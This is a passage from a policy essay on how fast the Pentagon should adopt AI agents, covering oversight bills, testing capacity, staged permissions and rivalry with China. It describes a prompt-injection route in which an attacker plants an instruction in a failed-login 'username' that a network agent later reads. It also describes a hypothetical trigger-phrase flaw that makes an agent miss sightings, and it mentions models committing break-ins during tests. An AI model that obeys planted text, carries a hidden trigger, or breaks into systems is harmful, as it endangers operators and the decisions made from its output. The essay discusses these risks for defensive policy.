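Security got more attention in Congress in October. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on subjects that included cybersecurity safeguards for military AI. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would go further, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense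 guardrails in place". The bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to report national security incidents within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

Under such a law, the Pentagon would quickly hear about break-ins like those that models carried out during tests in 2026. The law would not fix the open folder on the air base's shared drive, because its duties apply only to suppliers.

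Requiring independent testing of every model before adoption would also run into a shortage of testers. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that DOT&E had 45 positions in September 2025, after Hegseth's cuts. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The AI office's responsible-AI unit began building clearer test procedures in the spring, then lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but as of August the Pentagon had set up none of them.

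Testing first could therefore mean waiting indefinitely unless Congress pays for more testers. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund testers at universities and federally funded research centres, which would also reduce the Pentagon's reliance on suppliers' own benchmarks. Someone would still have to publish the results. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complains that the Pentagon has withheld unclassified DOT&E reports from the public.

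### The case for stages

Kane and Chaudhry propose provisional security approval for fast-changing models, along with separate testing requirements that nobody could relax. Independent testers would check whether a model does its job, try to hijack it through prompt injection, and repeat the tests for each new version. Kane and Chaudhry argue that a model with quick security clearance but no proven accuracy should not be used in a targeting cell.

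Some commanders apply a similar idea to what agents may do. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank's Army command loosens the restrictions on its defensive agents as people check their work. Stanton wants his networks simplified and operators trained before agents change settings on those networks.

An agent in the supply office might begin by reading one folder and drafting the Friday report. Once it had its own login and someone was reviewing its logs, it could prepare orders for the clerk to place. It would place orders itself only after testers had tried hard to hijack it and the staff had shown they could cancel a bad order in time.

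Adopting in stages is hard to stick to. The tests behind each permission become outdated whenever the supplier replaces the model. The January strategy also has the AI office rank many of the Pentagon's AI projects by speed and impact, which gives project leaders a reason to widen permissions early. Permissions that expire unless someone retests the agent would help with both problems, but the Pentagon lacks the testers to do this.

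### Four uses compared

How fast to move depends a great deal on what the AI is for.

| Use | Who can supply its input | What it can change | Can staff undo errors? | What waiting loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for unclassified drafting | The user, and strangers whose text the user pastes in | Nothing directly | Yes, until someone acts on the draft | Staff time |
| Coding agent on NIPRNet | The programmer, and whoever wrote the code and web pages it reads | Code, and any server its login can reach | Usually for code; leaked passwords need replacing | Faster repair of old software |
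| Analysis tool on an isolated classified network | Analysts, and enemies whose documents they import | Nothing directly, but commanders act on its results | Yes for a report, no for a strike | Speed in planning and targeting |
| Agent that changes network settings | Administrators, and anyone whose activity appears in its logs | Connections and access for thousands of devices | Often for the setting, not always for the consequences | Faster response to automated attacks |

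The GenAI.mil chatbot is the easiest to justify, and closing it would probably push some of its users to public chatbots. The main danger is carelessness. Michael Aaron Cody argued in Foreign Policy In Focus that America's adversaries "only have to wait for discipline to erode". That danger is a weak reason to close the portal, though it does justify keeping the most sensitive files out of it.

A coding agent can do much of its work in a sandbox that holds a copy of the code and no passwords, with a programmer reviewing the result. The Pentagon could reasonably allow that now. Giving the agent a programmer's administrative login on NIPRNet, as the Accenture contractor allegedly did, is far riskier because the agent reads code and web pages written by strangers, and a stolen password works until somebody notices the theft and changes it.

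The classified analysis tool's mistakes can be the hardest to reverse, even though its isolated network blocks the simplest kinds of theft and makes it look the safest. Kane and Chaudhry recall that in 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their operators had come to trust them. Using the analysis tool to search and summarize is defensible if analysts check the original documents, but letting it rank targets is much harder to defend until someone has measured its accuracy.

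The case for waiting is strongest for the agent that changes network settings. Outsiders can get text to it without breaking into the network. For example, an attacker could try to log in with a "username" that is an instruction to the agent. The login fails, but the network records the attempt, and the agent later reads the record. Poor documentation also affects this agent the most, as in the example of the undocumented radio link. It could start by recommending changes or making them on a digital twin. The Army might still let it disconnect a single office computer during an attack, since an administrator can easily reconnect it.

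### The race with rivals

Competition with China is a good reason not to wait for perfect security. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the People's Liberation Army has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence infrastructure. If these models let Chinese commanders plan much faster, an American military without them could lose a war it might otherwise have won.

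China's military strength is a poor reason to accept a flaw that China could exploit. Suppose an AI agent that reads reports for a naval headquarters misses 2% of ship sightings at random. Officers might accept this, since the agent reads far more reports than they can. Now suppose it misses sightings only when a report contains a certain phrase, and a rival navy knows the phrase. The agent could work well for years, with an average error rate far below 2%, and then fail on the day the rival's fleet sailed. A rival's strength makes waiting more dangerous, but it also makes this kind of flaw more dangerous, because the rival would be the one exploiting it.

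Relying on commercial models weakens the race argument further. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that adversaries can copy much of what the underlying models do from the public versions, without breaching the Pentagon's systems. Any lead the Pentagon gains by adopting such a model may therefore be short.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how broadly a force uses a capability than on who fields the most advanced version first. If so, a force gains little by fielding agents a month earlier, and could lose much more if a breach made commanders switch them off. China faces the same problem, and if it rushes insecure agents onto its networks, the United States may gain more by exploiting them than by doing the same.

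The race argument is more convincing for tools whose benefits outweigh the harm from even a deliberate attack. It is especially convincing for defensive tools, because refusing them wouldn't make the old server safer.

### Repairing networks without AI

Much of the neglected maintenance doesn't need AI. The air base can close the open folder, replace the shared password and switch off servers that nobody uses. AI that only writes patches would also do little to speed up the testing and approval that follow.

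Repairing every flaw by hand before adopting AI could easily mean never adopting it, because new flaws may be found faster than staff can fix them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base has 200 known flaws, fixes 10 a month and learns of 8 new ones a month. It would clear the backlog in 100 months. If AI doubled the number of new flaws found to 16 a month, the backlog would grow by 6 a month and the base would never clear it. If AI also let the staff fix 20 a month, they would clear it in 50 months.

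Some people outside the Pentagon draw a similar conclusion. Ondrejka (2026) argues in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that security teams need the most capable models, and supports the president's June promise to provide them "without delay". Cirrone (2026) reports in *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats* that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration in November to deploy defensive AI tools and regulate autonomous agents. These requests are compatible, because AI can help with repairs without controlling a live network. A model can search a copy of the source code for flaws in a sandbox, write a patch and suggest tests, and people can then install the patch. The Mythos test on classified systems suggests that the searching, at least, would be fast. The military would have to guard the results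 closely, as it would the assessments that CSET's proposed agent would collect.

An office can also repair first on a smaller scale, fixing only what its agent will touch. Before the supply office turns its agent on, someone could move the spreadsheets the agent needs into a clean folder, give it its own restricted login, and send its logs to a server that somebody checks. That might take a few weeks, and the base could work on the other 200 flaws meanwhile.
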